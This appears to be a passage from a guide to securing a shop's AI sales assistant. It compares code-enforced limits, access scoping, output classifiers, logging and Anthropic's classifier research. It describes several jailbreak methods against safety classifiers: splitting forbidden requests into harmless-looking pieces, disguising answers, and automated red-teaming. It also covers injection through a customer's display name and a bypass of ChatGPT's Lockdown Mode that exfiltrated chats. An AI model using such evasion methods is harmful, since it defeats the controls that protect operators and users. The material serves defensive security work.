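The inventory program can work out which products have room for a discount and return only the lowest price the assistant may offer, which is $360 for the espresso machine. These prices could also leak information if the discount limit varied by product. If the shop allowed 10% off products with a high markup and 3% off the others, a patient shopper could tell them apart by asking for the lowest price of each.

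The secret can also come back through a tool, as internal data did in the Quarkslab test. If the inventory program returns a product's whole record, the supplier's price will be in the context again. The program should return only what a customer is allowed to see.

The rest of the system prompt then needs much less secrecy. OWASP points out that attackers can work out many of an assistant's rules by watching how it responds. Anthropic says it doesn't intend to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, and it publishes its own prompts. An operator may still want to keep its prompt from competitors, but a leak would no longer expose the $260.

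### Tying access to the customer's account

If the assistant can look up orders, the software should take the customer's identity from the login and return only that customer's orders. Even if a shopper claims to be the owner and the model believes it, the shopper will see only their own orders. This works against people who lie about having permission, as many of the hackers in Cisco Talos's logs did.

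David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its access should drop to what that person is allowed. An assistant that helps staff look up supplier prices should lose that ability while it reads a customer's email. OWASP similarly recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the access it needs. For the kitchen shop, this means maintaining two assistants and making customers log in before they can ask about an order.

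The control fails if someone steals a customer's password, or if the software relies on a customer number written by the model. A less obvious mistake is to copy a customer's display name into the system prompt so the assistant can greet them. Whatever the customer enters as a name then reaches the model with the operator's authority. GitHub's *System prompt injection*, which documents a rule in the company's code-scanning tool, recommends putting user text in user messages instead. If the text must go into the system prompt, the software should accept only values from a fixed list.

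### Filtering replies before the customer sees them

The simplest filter searches each draft for text such as "$260" or "30% off". It takes almost no computation and catches obvious lapses, but it misses a price written in words or a markup that lets the customer calculate it. David C likewise warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases in users' messages, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase.

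A second model, called a *classifier*, can judge what a reply means. OWASP prefers an independent check like this to an instruction in the system prompt. The attacker then has to get the assistant to break the rule in a reply that the classifier also accepts. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, and the assistant broke the rule on 1% of attempts and the classifier missed 5% of rule-breaking replies, only 0.05% of attempts would succeed. But a cleverly disguised reply might get past both, as many adaptive attacks did when Kariyappa and Suh had models check themselves.

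Anthropic has published detailed results for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers enforce the rules of the model's maker rather than those of an operator. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which it can revise as threats change. The first version used one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies. Anthropic reports that it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

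Attackers got around the two separate classifiers by spreading a forbidden request over several harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with the message that prompted it. This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheap first stage that checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

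In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which uses the activations that the main model has already computed. At each token, it calculates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight. About 5.5% of real traffic triggered this second check.

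| System | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final version of the protection adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model.

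The evidence that the final version is also the most robust is weaker, because it is based on very few successful jailbreaks. If the final version had been as easy to break as the older design, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. The new design also accounts for little of the 87% drop in refusal rate that Anthropic reports, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, because the older design's rate was only 0.073% in this comparison.

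Nobody in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from either two-stage system. Experts outside the program found some for the version without a probe, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Automation has since made this kind of search much faster. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that people in one bounty program for the biology classifiers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anthropic then built an automated attacker and compared it with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker took 24 to 48 hours, won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Ordinary attackers don't have this system, but a classifier that holds out against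 people for weeks may not hold out for long against a similar program.

The kitchen shop would struggle to match even the cost of Anthropic's system. An operator that rents a model usually can't read its activations, so the shop would have to pay for a separate classifier to check the model's replies. Telling good replies from bad ones could also be harder, because the shop's customers ask about discounts all the time. Suppose the classifier blocks 95% of bad replies and 1% of good ones. In a month with 100,000 replies, ten of them bad, it would block nine or ten bad replies and about 1,000 good ones.

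A stricter filter catches more bad replies but also blocks more good ones. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wider "safety margin" than it used for earlier models, so they block some harmless requests that the company would prefer to allow. That may be worthwhile when the danger is a serious cyberattack. But a shop that blocked every reply mentioning a discount would turn away customers to protect a 10% limit that its checkout can enforce without blocking any replies.

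### Limiting and logging attempts

Limiting the number of attempts slows people who rely on repeated tries, but it also locks out some honest customers and does little against someone who has copied a message that usually works.

Logs help the shop notice attacks that its other controls miss. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and its tool use. Attackers usually have to refine their approach, so failed tool requests may reveal them early. For example, if the coupon tool rejects a request for 30% off, the owner knows the assistant tried to exceed the limit, even if the conversation looked harmless to a filter.

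Somebody has to read the logs, which may contain customers' names and addresses that a thief would want. A model can do some of the sorting. In Zhang, Xia and colleagues' *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Claude Fable 5 assessed each conversation right after replying. It flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had given high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because this check comes after the reply, it can flag an order in time to cancel it, but the customer may already have read any secret the reply revealed.

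### When an outside control has a flaw

Controls outside the model can fail too. Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle very sensitive information. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live web browsing, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to extract data even if hostile text manipulates the model. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around it.

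The flaw was in how ChatGPT displayed web page previews. OpenAI had isolated them from the rest of the application, but some content they could open escaped those restrictions. An attacker could use this to take a user's chat data, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The victim here was the user, but an operator could make a similar mistake. The kitchen shop's coupon limit would be useless if another tool let the assistant change the list price.

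OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers after Check Point reported it. A programmer can find and remove the cause of a flaw like this, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a model's tendency to give in to users.

A control also has to be running. Constantin reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A simple limit in code is easy to test. After each software update, the kitchen shop can request 10% off from the coupon tool and then 11%. If the tool accepts the first and rejects the second, the limit is working. Testing the same rule in a system prompt might take thousands of conversations, and the result would still be an estimate.

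### Rules that code can't check

A program can compare a price with a limit, but it can't easily check whether a reply is friendly, whether a question about coffee farming is on topic for a kitchen shop, or whether a grinder suits a particular customer. OWASP advises against using system prompts to control behavior "where possible", which allows for rules that code can't easily enforce. A classifier can help, but it is another model making a judgment, so the system prompt and the model's training remain the main control for these rules.

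When a system prompt cannot protect a rule, operators can often move part of that rule into code. If the assistant should recommend only products the shop sells, the software can check each recommendation against the catalog. If a customer wants a refund for a scratched machine, the assistant can collect photographs and a description, and a member of staff can decide how much to pay. The assistant still handles most of the request, but the customer can no longer persuade it to issue a refund.

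Users can still get around rules about tone and topic, but the harm is usually tolerable. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models nearly always kept to a permitted topic, and a shopper who gets the kitchen assistant to write a computer program costs the shop very little. The larger risk is embarrassment if the conversation spreads online, as happened to the Chevrolet dealership.

Bad advice can do more harm, even without an attacker. A customer who asks how to clean an espresso machine's boiler needs to know that it must cool and lose pressure first. An otherwise good answer that left this out could get someone burned, and the shop can't write a program that recognizes every dangerous omission. The shop could send the manufacturer's instructions whenever someone asks about the boiler, or pass the question to a person, but both make the assistant less useful. If the shop can't do either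 and can't accept the remaining risk, David C advises that this may not be a good use for a language model.
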